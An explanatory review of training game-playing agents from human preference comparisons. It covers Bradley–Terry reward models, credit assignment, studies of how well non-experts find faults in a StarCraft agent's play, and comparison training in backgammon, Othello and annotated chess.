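# Human preference feedback for competitive game-playing agents, and how good non-experts' comparisons are

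## What does a game-playing agent learn from human judgements?

Many of the strongest game-playing programs, or agents, learned from the results of games they played against themselves, without anyone judging single moves. In learning from human feedback, people compare two moves, positions, clips or whole games and say which is better, and a training program uses many of these comparisons to change the agent. The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit the idea of learning from pairwise preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

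An agent that wins most of its games can still play moves that a person reviewing the game recognises as bad. Whether that person's judgement helps train the agent depends on what the agent lacks, which depends on how it works.

### One chess position

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) describes a position in which Black is in check and can move the king to h8 or push a pawn to g6. The king move looks harmless, but White then traps a black rook by advancing a pawn to f5, and after a few delaying checks Black has to give up at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. Pushing the pawn to g6 prevents this.

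The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually a probability for every legal move, such as 60% for the king move and 30% for the pawn move. Its *evaluation function* gives a position a score for how good it is for one side. A simple one counts pieces, so its score shows no loss right after the king move, because White hasn't captured anything yet.

*Search* means looking ahead through moves and replies before choosing a move. Its depth is measured in plies, where one ply is one player's turn. A two-ply search covers Black's move and White's reply, then applies the evaluation function while the doomed rook is still on the board. Ramanujan and his co-authors found that such a search picks the king move, while an eight-ply search picks the pawn move. Searching deeper greatly increases the number of lines to examine. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, estimates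 that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which makes more than two trillion lines (35⁸) at eight plies. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess, skips branches that a competent opponent would never allow. *DeepChess* (2017) reports that this halves the exponent, which still leaves about 1.5 million lines (35⁴).

In *self-play*, an agent plays against copies of itself and uses the results to adjust its policy and evaluation function. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, learned to evaluate positions entirely through self-play, starting from only the rules.

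An *Elo rating* measures how strong the resulting player is. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76 in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation. Ratings are a poor way to check whether a particular mistake has gone away. If the agent learns to avoid the king move, and this turns one game in a thousand from a loss into a win, the gain against an equal opponent is less than one Elo point.

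### Why ask people when the game already has a winner

The *win signal* is the reward from the game's own result, typically +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it arrives only at the end. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that in chess the result depends on the whole sequence of moves, not the last move alone. If Black plays the king to h8 and loses thirty moves later, the crudest training method makes every one of Black's moves in that game a little less likely, including the good ones. Over very many games, the good moves become more likely again because they also appear in wins. The difficulty of telling which moves led to the result is known as the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and stresses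 that delayed feedback makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from one that good decisions produced.

Agents can partly remedy this themselves by learning *action values*, the expected result if the agent plays a given move now and follows its policy afterwards. When a reviewer says that the pawn move in the example was better, she is judging very nearly the gap between the two moves' action values. The match is inexact because she tends to assume good play from there on, which this particular agent may not manage. Her comparison immediately gives the sign of that gap for one position, while the agent estimates the gap slowly from the results of self-play. The comparison helps only if she is right about which move is better and the agent is wrong.

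Such positions should exist, partly because self-play cannot cover the whole game. Plaat gives an estimate of 10^47 for the number of chess positions. A billion training games of a hundred positions each would visit at most 10^11 of them, and those would be the positions that the agent's own play leads to. If both copies of the agent avoid some type of position, self-play produces no results from it, and the evaluation function has to extrapolate. An outside opponent can still steer the game into such a position.

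A serious objection to using human judgements is that people often misjudge who is winning, whereas the win signal is always correct about who won. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* attributes the limit on older engines to the chess mastery of the people who wrote their evaluation functions by hand. Self-play removed that limit by taking people out of training, and human feedback could bring it back. The usual reply, which Kaufmann and colleagues make for human feedback in general, is that people can judge behaviour without being near-optimal performers themselves, whereas an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to surpass the demonstrator. That seems right for some errors, but it is much less obvious for positions that the judge does not understand. Most of the disagreement about non-experts is about how common those positions are.

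Many Atari games award points throughout play, not just at the end, so evidence from them is more relevant to how agents learn from comparisons than to the problem of finding the one decision that lost a long game.

### Tactical errors and strategic judgement

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes tactics as calculating moves and replies to see whether some sequence forces an advantage, and strategy as judging a position without much calculation. Plaat defines the two in terms of how a program plays. In a tactical situation, the evaluation changes sharply within a few moves, as when a queen is captured, and search can deal with it. Strategic effects typically lie beyond the reach of the search, so the evaluation function has to account for them. He places chess towards the tactical end and Go towards the strategic end, since a Go stone stays where it is and usually exerts influence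 until the game is over. In StarCraft, a real-time war game, building up an army is strategy and fighting the battle is tactics.

A *tactical error* is a move whose harm shows within a few moves, and a *strategic judgement* is an assessment of long-term prospects that short calculation does not settle. But "a few" and "short" depend on who is calculating. A player who looks two plies ahead has to judge the danger to Black's rook from how few squares it seems to have, while one who looks eight plies ahead can calculate it. Ramanujan and colleagues call the king move a *soft trap*, a move after which the opponent has a sequence of *k* moves that improves the opponent's evaluation by at least a fixed margin. Someone has to choose both *k* and the margin. In 50 complete grandmaster games, they found that 52% contained at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search disagreed significantly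 about the value of the best move. This compares two machine searches, so it doesn't show how many of these traps a human reviewer would notice.

Even a single engine does not search every line to the same depth. An engine that reports a search depth of 20 has followed promising lines further than that and dropped others early, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains for Stockfish. At any depth, a search can stop in the middle of an exchange and return a misleading score. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes this *horizon effect* and the standard countermeasure, which is to extend the search slightly along certain moves.

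The distinction matters for human feedback because people can check a tactical claim by playing out the line. A club player who suspects that the king move loses material can do this on a board, but nobody can do it for the claim that a pawn structure will be weak in forty moves. Non-experts are therefore probably most reliable on tactical errors, which a deep-searching agent makes least often. Their help is more useful to an agent that plays from its policy alone, as many video-game agents do.

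Different abilities can lead to the same good choice, so the choice alone does not show which one was used. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classify 84 groups of chess studies and distinguish calculation from planning "beyond immediate tactical calculation". They do not accept high move quality alone as evidence of planning. Likewise, a person who picks the better of two moves may have judged the position, or may only have seen that the other move loses a rook.

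### The loop

The standard procedure runs as follows, with the chess agent as the example.

1. The agent plays, and the program stores the games.
2. The program or a person selects pairs to compare. Christiano and colleagues let the program choose: it trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. In a *post-game review*, where someone goes through a finished game to find and judge the decisions that mattered, the person chooses.
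3. People compare. They prefer one option, call the two equal, or decline because they cannot tell.
4. A program fits a *reward model* to all the comparisons so far. This is a function, usually a neural network, that scores play as the people who compared it would.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent's play earns a higher score from the reward model. Many versions add a penalty for moving far from the policy the agent started with, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. The new games go back to step 2.

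The return to step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it can leave the agent training on a misleading reward. A reward model is reliable only for the kind of play that people have compared, and training moves the agent away from that play. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their agent for Pong, a table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. Comparisons collected later in training would have included those rallies, and people could have marked them down.

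The two ways of choosing pairs in step 2 also give people different tasks. A contractor who gets two clips from a program only has to say which is better, while a reviewer of a finished game first has to find the moment worth asking about. A study of the contractor's task gives no evidence on whether a reviewer can find that moment.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives option A the score r(A) and option B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

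$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. Only the difference between clips' scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

Fitting means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all compared pairs:

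$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1 if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. Pairs that people could not compare are excluded.

Suppose the model scores the pawn move at 2 and the king move at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers the pawn move is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If she prefers the pawn move, the loss for that pair is 0.31 and the fit barely changes. If she prefers the king move, the loss is 1.31 and the scores move closer together, by about 2.7 times as much as the expected answer would move them apart. If a hundred reviewers split 73 to 27, these adjustments balance when the difference is almost exactly 1.

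The reward model learns how people's preferences split, but not why. If 73 of 100 club players prefer the losing king move for the same bad reason, the model learns the wrong order as confidently as it would learn the right one from the same split. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95, which limits how much one careless click on an obvious pair can distort the fit. It does not correct an error that most reviewers share.

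Elo ratings use the same formula with different units. Christiano and colleagues compare the two, noting that a reward gap predicts which clip a person picks just as a rating gap predicts who wins a game. A score difference of 1 is about 174 points on the logistic version of the Elo scale, and FIDE's table also gives a scoring probability of 0.73 for that gap.

A preference model that gives each option a single score assumes that preferences are transitive, and this assumption deserves more suspicion in games than it usually gets. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* names it as the model's main limitation. Playing styles can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, if the attacker beats the builder, the builder beats the defender, and the defender beats the attacker. If reviewers report this correctly, and in equal numbers for each pairing, the model can do no better than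 give all three styles the same score. This is less of a problem when reviewers compare two moves in the same position, since each move has some chance of winning against a given opponent and those chances can be ranked.

### Where the comparisons come from

The loop above assumes *stated judgements*, where someone looks at two options and says which they prefer. These are slow to collect, but the collector chooses which pairs to ask about.

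Moves that people have played are far more plentiful. A player who chose one of 35 legal moves has implicitly ranked it above the other 34. Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon evaluation function on expert choices of this kind in the late 1980s. But these choices reflect players' judgements only loosely, because players move under time pressure and in hope, and may reject their own move an hour later. Kaufmann and colleagues note more generally that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

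*Synthetic comparisons* come from a program, instead of a person, that has access to the true score, such as the points in an Atari game or a strong engine's evaluation of a chess position, and picks the option with the higher score. Christiano and colleagues used such a program alongside their human contractors. Synthetic comparisons are useful for testing whether the fitting and training work when every answer is correct, so the results cannot show how well they would work with people's answers.

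Some newer work uses neither a known score nor a human judge. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a vision-language model describes video clips of two trained racing agents side by side, and a language model then picks the better agent, with no option for a tie. This is therefore weak evidence about either known scores or human judgements.

### Who counts as a non-expert

The term "non-expert" covers people with very different levels of skill. Christiano and colleagues used contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for most of the robotics tasks, had not seen the environment before. Such a person may never have played the game. A casual chess player knows the rules and the value of the pieces. A club player has studied, plays rated games and can calculate several moves ahead. FIDE's published list starts at a rating of 1400, and a player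 must have reached 2500 at some point to earn the grandmaster title. When a 1500-rated club player faces a 2500-rated grandmaster, FIDE's table rounds the grandmaster's expected score to 1.0.

Even an expert reviewer would lose to a modern chess engine. But a rating measures how well someone finds moves during a timed game, while a reviewer has no time limit and knows how the game ended.

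## How well can people find an agent's mistake by reviewing a finished game?

A reviewer who wants to know why an agent lost has to work backwards from the result. Suppose Black plays the losing king move from the chess example and resigns thirty moves later. By then the two players have made about sixty more moves. Many of these are more dramatic than the quiet king move into the corner, and some of Black's look terrible only because the position was already lost. A training program has the same credit assignment problem, but it can average over a very large number of games, while the reviewer has only one.

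Reviewers spend much of their effort just following what happened. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, gave ten pairs of StarCraft players a 16-minute replay and asked them to write down every decision that was critically important to the outcome. The players believed that one side was an unfinished AI, though both sides were human professionals. They could pause, rewind and look up any unit, yet they still missed events that mattered to them. Of the 202 player questions the researchers classified, 148 were about what was happening in the game and only 8 were about whether an action was good or bad. The pairs wrote down 228 decisions, about 23 per pair. The researchers did not test whether these decisions were critical, but it seems unlikely that 23 separate decisions determined the outcome of a 16-minute game.

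Knowing that the agent lost helps a reviewer, because a lost game probably contains a mistake. But knowing the result also distorts her judgement. People tend to rate a decision by its result (outcome bias) and to believe afterwards that the result was easier to foresee than it was (hindsight bias). Both biases can make the moves of a lost game look worse than they were and the moves of a won game look better. An agent that wins nine games in ten probably makes many of its mistakes in games it wins, where a reviewer is least likely to look for them.

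### After-Action Review for AI

A group at Oregon State University built a procedure for reviewing an agent's play and tested it on a StarCraft II game that the group designed. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the procedure from the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. In the Army's version, a leader takes the team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. Dodge and colleagues kept this sequence of questions but gave it to one person reviewing an agent, who knows the game but not machine learning. They wanted to help that person decide when to rely on the agent, not to collect comparisons for training it.

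In the game, Tug of War, two agents fight along two lanes, and each has a base at its own end of each lane. At decision points every 30 seconds, each side can spend money on buildings in one of the lanes. The buildings produce marines, immortals or banelings, which march down the lane and fight without further orders. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. A side wins by destroying one enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the side whose base has the lowest health loses.

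In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried the procedure on 11 students who knew real-time strategy games.

1. A facilitator explains the game and how the review will run.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before the next three rounds, the reviewer says what she thinks should happen in them.
4. She watches the rounds and describes what happened.
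5. She says why she thinks it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card. The facilitator then shows her a diagram of the agent's search, and she explains the agent's choice from that.
6. She says whether she would let the agent make such decisions on her behalf, and what she would change about them.
7. After the last set of rounds, she answers a questionnaire about the whole game.

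The students repeated steps 3 to 6 for eight of the game's 22 decision points in about 50 minutes. That pace is reasonable for deciding whether to trust an agent but slow for training one, because reviewing a thousand decisions would take roughly a hundred hours.

Step 3 probably reduces hindsight bias the most, because the reviewer commits to a view of what should happen next before she sees what does. But it protects her only for the next few rounds. If she already knows who won the game, that may still influence her view.

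### A test with known faults

Checking reviewers' accuracy requires knowing the correct answers in advance. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) therefore collected errors from a trained agent and asked players to find them.

The agent plays Tug of War by searching two rounds ahead using neural networks. An action-ranking function picks the 20 most promising purchases for the agent and the 10 most promising replies. A transition function predicts the game state after both sides buy, and an evaluation function estimates each side's chances in the last predicted state. Khanna and colleagues call a decision that a knowledgeable player finds inadequate a *failure*, and the wrong reasoning behind it a *fault*.

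Their experiment scored ten faults, five at each of two decision points, all of them errors in the predictions or win chances displayed in the search tree. In one, the agent predicted 21 of its own marines in a lane where it had buildings for four. In another, the evaluation function predicted a win even though the agent's base was down to zero health, which ends the game. The agent had made errors of these kinds on its own, but the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten because players in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtler originals.

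The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. The researchers assigned them by coin flip, 33 to a group that used AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, everyone watched the same replay, saw the same part of the search tree and looked for problems. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision point. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the agent would lose and that anything they thought was a problem counted as one. People in the AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change. They could label each problem in their own words and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

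Each fault was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the error correctly, with half a point for a partial description. *Recall* is a participant's score divided by the 20 points available. *Precision* is the same score divided by twice the number of problems the participant reported.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
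| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

A typical participant with AAR/AI filed 13 reports and received credit equivalent to two or three complete finds, while one without it filed six and received credit for less than one. The difference in recall is large and very unlikely to be chance, but the difference in precision only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046). The AAR/AI group did better on all ten faults, including one that nobody in the comparison group found. Its average recall was about three times as high. Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI participants were almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure compares odds, which are the chance of finding the fault divided by the chance of missing it.

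Repeated reports of the same fault, incomplete descriptions, and correct reports of weaknesses outside the list of ten all lower precision, so fewer than 82% of the reports may have been false alarms. Still, training an agent on all of these reports without checking them would mean training it mostly on noise.

It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. The AAR/AI group had extra questions, labels and a fixed order of work, but it also spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the gain may come from looking for longer. The reason for the gain matters little to someone who just wants better reviews, but a simpler instruction to take more time might achieve part of the same effect.

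The figures probably overstate how well players would do in an ordinary review, because the researchers chose the two decisions, enlarged most of the faults, and cut the tree down to a part that contained every fault. However, sessions lasted only two hours, and Khanna and colleagues think more time would have raised the scores.

The larger limitation for training agents is that the experiment tests whether players can find errors in an agent's displayed reasoning, and doesn't measure how often they can pick out the move that lost the game. Participants often found errors by checking the tree for contradictions, such as a prediction that listed nine marines but displayed six. This takes some patience and knowledge of the rules, but very little judgement about who is winning. Recall was nearly the same for faults in the evaluation function (21% with AAR/AI) as for faults in the transition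 function (26%), but the evaluation faults were also obvious contradictions, such as a predicted win with a destroyed base. Even when a prediction is wrong, the agent may not make a bad purchase.

### What reviewers feel they have learned

Reviewers' impressions of AAR/AI are much more favourable than those scores. Of the eleven students Mai and colleagues studied, only one said the procedure had not helped, and others said it kept their thinking organised or logical. The researchers also classified the students' remarks on a scale of understanding from education research. Every student at some point reached the second-highest level, which requires taking a position on the agent's decisions and justifying it.

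Reviewers can argue well for a wrong conclusion. Several students were sure they had recognised a long-term plan, and one was certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. But the search looked only two rounds ahead, so even if the agent had a plan of many steps, the diagram could not have shown it. These students had read the diagram carefully and felt that they understood the agent, which a post-game questionnaire would have recorded as success.

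The same gap appears when people review their own play. In *TactiPlay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 amateur badminton players reviewed their matches. Two professionals rated the players' written reflections as more concrete and appropriate when the players used the paper's new system than when they used a simpler report. Chen and colleagues caution that neither these ratings nor the players' own opinions show whether each diagnosis is correct.

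### Developers inspecting their own agent

People who built the agent have an obvious advantage in reading its search tree. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of the Tug of War agent by three of the system's main software developers and two of the designers of its architecture and learning algorithms. The five spent about four hours together on 13 games that the agent had lost. Because they were all AI experts, their review is little evidence of what players could do with the same tree.

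The developers had to decide where to look, unlike the players in the fault-finding experiment. They soon stopped reviewing the early part of each game, where the agent's estimated chance of winning was about the same for every purchase. They focused instead on decisions just before a sudden drop in that estimate and decisions where it varied sharply between purchases.

This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on the evaluation function the reviewers are trying to check. In the chess example, the score from a two-ply search drops only when the capture of the rook is at most two plies away, so the drop comes after the mistake. The flat estimates early in the game are ambiguous for the same reason. Lam and colleagues attribute them to a strong agent's ability to recover from an early error. The estimates could also be flat because the evaluation function cannot distinguish good early purchases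 from bad ones. In that case, the developers skipped the mistakes whose effects appear much later, which are the hardest to find any other way.

The errors they did find were like those in the fault-finding experiment, which used the same kind of agent. The transition function predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules forbid, and that two immortals would appear for a player who had no building to produce them. In another case, two nearly identical series of purchases led to opposite predictions about which enemy base would be destroyed.

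The developers then wrote a script to look for rising base health in six lost games. In four of them, the agent had made this error at the decision point just before defeat. Once someone can describe an error in general terms, a program can search for more cases, which is much less work than reviewing every game by hand. However, the script examined only lost games. If the error is equally common in won games, it may have had nothing to do with the losses.

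Nobody had a complete list of the agent's flaws, so the share that the five developers found is unknown. The case study also didn't include fixing the flaws, but Lam and colleagues suggest training the agent more on positions where its bases have very low health. These positions are rare late in training because the agent usually wins.

### Finding the decision that mattered

Players who did not build the agent need more help in choosing where to look. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues note in *Why did my AI agent lose?* that earlier AAR/AI studies had reviewers analyse pre-selected decisions with known problems. They address this with a three-level interface. The reviewer starts with the whole game, using charts of the bases' health, the forces in each lane and the agent's estimated chances over time, and marks moments to examine more closely. She then takes one decision, predicts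 what the agent will do, watches the replay and describes what it did. Finally, she can look for the reason in the search tree for that decision.

Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary player, Jane, who reviews a game played by their trained agent. Jane notices that the agent's bottom base starts losing health at decision point 13. She uses the chart of forces to trace this back to decision point 11, where the opponent bought nine marines in the bottom lane and the agent had predicted a single immortal. She expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane at decision point 12, but it builds in the top lane, and she concludes that this purchase led to the loss.

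This is much closer to what training from comparisons needs, since Jane works back from a visible result to an earlier move and can say roughly what the agent should have done. But the designers wrote her scenario knowing how it would end. It shows that the interface can support this reasoning. It doesn't show how many real players would follow it, or how many would instead stop at some other purchase. Jane's verdict is also untested, because nobody went back to decision point 12, made a purchase in the bottom lane, and played on from there.

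### Blaming the wrong decision

After a bad result, people may focus on a decision that had little to do with it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, looked for this in a naval battle game. They analysed data from 26 video game players. Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and divided five aircraft between defence and attack once a minute, for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Each person played six games and received a final score after each one.

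In these games, defence timing affected the score more than attack timing, and players scored best when they launched defenders late and gradually. But after a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their overall defensive strategy unchanged. After a good result, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Players also chose more cautious strategies overall after heavy losses than after large wins (p = 0.043), but this difference was not significant when the researchers included milder results.

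Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the attack for failures that came mainly from the defence. That is plausible, but they inferred the blame from what players changed in their next game, and a player might delay the attack just to try something new. After every game, the researchers also asked players whether each adviser had given a completely incorrect suggestion. This measures blame more directly, but they have not yet analysed the answers. Their standard for the right correction was only the strategy that happened to score best in these games. Players could also see a running score, so the feedback was not entirely delayed.

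Results from this game may not carry over to post-game review, because the players were adjusting their own tactics, with 30 seconds for each decision and no replay to study. A reviewer with a replay and plenty of time may do better. The AAR/AI studies don't show how knowing the result affects reviewers, because Khanna and colleagues told every participant that the agent would lose and Lam and colleagues used only lost games. Measuring that effect would require showing the same decisions to some reviewers who know how the game ended and to others who don't.

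If reviewers behave like the players in the naval game, their mistakes will harm training more than the same number of random mistakes would, because a shared habit of blaming the attack after a loss does not cancel out over many comparisons. The reward model would score early attacks too low, and training would make the agent more passive without fixing the defensive error that lost the games. Reviews of won games would do little to correct this if people mostly change nothing after a win.

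### What a review has to record

A remark such as "the agent defended badly" cannot be used for training because it does not give two options to compare. A usable review has to record the position, the move the agent played, a move the reviewer thinks was better, and how confident the reviewer is.

The reviewer should judge a move by what the agent could observe when it chose, so the record of the position should contain that information. In Tug of War, both sides choose their purchases at the same time, so neither can see what the other is buying. But a reviewer watching the replay knows that nine marines are about to appear in the bottom lane. If she marks the agent down for not preparing for them, the reward model receives a preference for defending the bottom lane in a position that gives no particular reason to do so.

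The reviewer has to name a specific better move. In Tug of War, the number of possible purchases ranges from tens to tens of thousands, and "build something in the bottom lane" covers a large share of them. In chess, a reviewer can write that Black should have pushed the pawn to g6, and published annotations often already pair a mistake with a better move. Naming an exact move also lets someone test the reviewer's judgment by playing on from that move.

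The AAR/AI forms come close to collecting comparisons of moves. Participants in the fault-finding experiment marked a location in the tree, described the problem and wrote what they would change, but the change was often to a prediction. One participant asked for a predicted state to contain three enemy marines, to match the previous prediction. That could help correct the transition function, which learns from examples of what happens next in the game, but it isn't a comparison of moves because it doesn't show which purchase was better.

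Participants could also mark a problem as "definitely" or "maybe", or withdraw it with "never mind". The Bradley–Terry loss can use such answers. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the pawn move is better, the training program can set μ to 0.8 for that move and 0.2 for the king move. The loss for that pair is then lowest when the pawn move scores about 1.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2). With a label of 1 for the pawn move, the loss keeps falling as that move's score rises further above the king move's, and a hesitant guess affects the reward model as much as a certain one.

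The program can use reviewers' stated confidence without adjustment only if reviewers who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. Someone has to check this first on positions where the answer is known, separately for players of different strengths.

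## Should reviewers compare moves, positions or whole games?

A reviewer who says Black should have pushed the pawn to g6 instead of moving the king to h8 is comparing two moves from one position. She could also judge that Black stood better at move 15 than at move 25, that Black played one stretch of ten moves better than another, or that this game was better played than yesterday's. A training program can fit scores to any of these comparisons, but each kind leaves something different undetermined.

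| The reviewer compares | Her answer establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves from one position | Which choice was better there | How good the position was to begin with |
| Two positions | Which one is more promising for a given side | Which decision led to the worse one |
| Two clips | Which stretch of play she liked better | Which action made the difference, and whether one clip started from an easier situation |
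| Two whole games | Which performance was better overall | Nearly everything about single decisions |

The evidence on moves and positions comes from board games, and strong players made most of the judgements. It therefore tests how well each kind of comparison trains an evaluation function when the judge is good, but provides little information about weaker judges.

### Two moves from one position

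In backgammon, a typical dice roll allows about 20 legal moves. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1988) describes a network that learned the game by comparing the positions these moves lead to.

Tesauro's earlier network scored one move at a time, so someone had to supply a score for each move in the training data. Scoring every legal move takes an expert far too long, and he argued that experts don't think in absolute scores. But the data must include hopeless moves, because a network trained without bad moves tends to give every move a high score. Recording which move an expert plays avoids these problems. That move counts as better than every other legal move, including the hopeless ones.

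The new network takes two positions as its input and learns to output 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. An ordinary network trained this way can contradict itself. Its answer may change when the two positions swap places, or it may rank *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Tesauro ruled out both faults by splitting the network into two halves. Each half sees only one position and reduces it to a single number. The halves use identical weights, and the output depends on one number minus the other:

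$$\text{output} = \sigma\big(f(a) - f(b)\big)$$

Here *f* is the calculation that both halves perform, and σ converts the difference between their results into a value between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the positions turns an output of 0.73 into 0.27. The preferences cannot form a cycle, because *f* gives each position a single number and numbers always have an order. *f* is an evaluation function, even though nobody gave the network scores to copy.

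The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. He trained separate networks for five kinds of position and tested each on 200 positions he had kept out of training. The table shows how often each network chose the move he had played.

| Kind of position | Scoring single moves | Comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking checkers off the board | 82% | 83% |
| Bringing the last checkers home | 54% | 60% |
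| Opponent taking checkers off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bringing checkers home | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

With 200 test positions, each figure has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, so any single row is weak evidence. The games are better evidence. The network's share of wins rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from an estimated 35% to 42% against Tesauro himself. The old network had made an atrocious blunder in about every other game, while the new one blundered less often and made mistakes that were easier to understand. Tesauro had also simplified the description of the board and removed a source of noise from the training scores, so comparison may not explain all of the improvement.

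In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) compared several learning methods using the same board features and the same 1,000 games from French Othello competitions. One method labelled every move a player chose as good and every rejected move as bad, whatever position it came from. Another paired each chosen move with every rejected move from the same position, after recolouring the board so that the player to move was always Black. The pairing method was the best of those tested, both at predicting players' moves and at playing Othello when looking one move ahead. The labelling method's poor results surprised Runarsson and Lucas.

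A likely reason is that a rejected move in a winning position often leads to a better board than the chosen move in a losing one, even though it is labelled as worse. Pairing moves from the same position removes this problem because whatever the two resulting boards share cancels out, but the comparison then can't be used to learn the value of those shared features. For example, if Black is a rook down after both moves, the comparison provides no evidence about what a rook is worth.

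Recorded choices also overstate the player's preferences. A player may think three moves are equally good and pick one, but the program treats that move as better than the other two. This did little harm in Othello, where Runarsson and Lucas removed the positions in which simulated games showed no clearly best move and found that predictions did not improve.

### What self-play added in backgammon

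Neurogammon, a network that Tesauro trained on recorded expert games, won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a successor that learned by playing itself. It moves its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one, and its last estimate towards the actual result. A version given only the number of checkers at each point on the board matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, the self-play program became much stronger than Neurogammon. The features were the same, so the difference must come largely from the kind and amount of training data.

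Tesauro also points out that experts can share mistaken beliefs. Over the previous 20 years, backgammon and Othello players had abandoned beliefs that experts once held almost unanimously. A network trained on expert choices also learns the experts' shared mistakes, and adding more games by the same experts does not correct them.

This is a strong argument against using human choices as the only training signal, but a much weaker one against using human comparisons to correct an agent already trained by self-play. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, trailed TD-Gammon for most of a 40-game session and finished one point ahead. He still saw minor technical errors in its endgames and in its decisions about doubling the stakes, but nobody in this work turned his criticisms into training data.

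### From question marks to comparisons

Chess players have long published reviews of finished games, in which they mark moves with standard symbols. From best to worst, these are "!!" (very good), "!" (good), "!?" (interesting), "?!" (speculative), "?" (poor) and "??" (very poor). Another set describes the position after a move, from a decisive advantage for White through equal chances to a decisive advantage for Black. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz turned the move symbols into comparisons, following the method of an earlier experiment in which Paulsen and Fürnkranz trained evaluation functions on the moves of players in different rating groups.

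In their example, Black has just made a mistake by moving the queen to g6, and the annotator marks this 12th move "?". White replies, and the annotator then considers three moves for Black:

- pushing a pawn to a5, marked "?!";
- taking on c2 with the queen, which ranks between the other two;
- taking on c2 with the knight, marked "??".

The program derives three comparisons from this. The pawn move beats both captures, and the queen capture beats the knight capture. White has the advantage even after the pawn move, so the comparisons rank the three moves without recording that all of them are bad.

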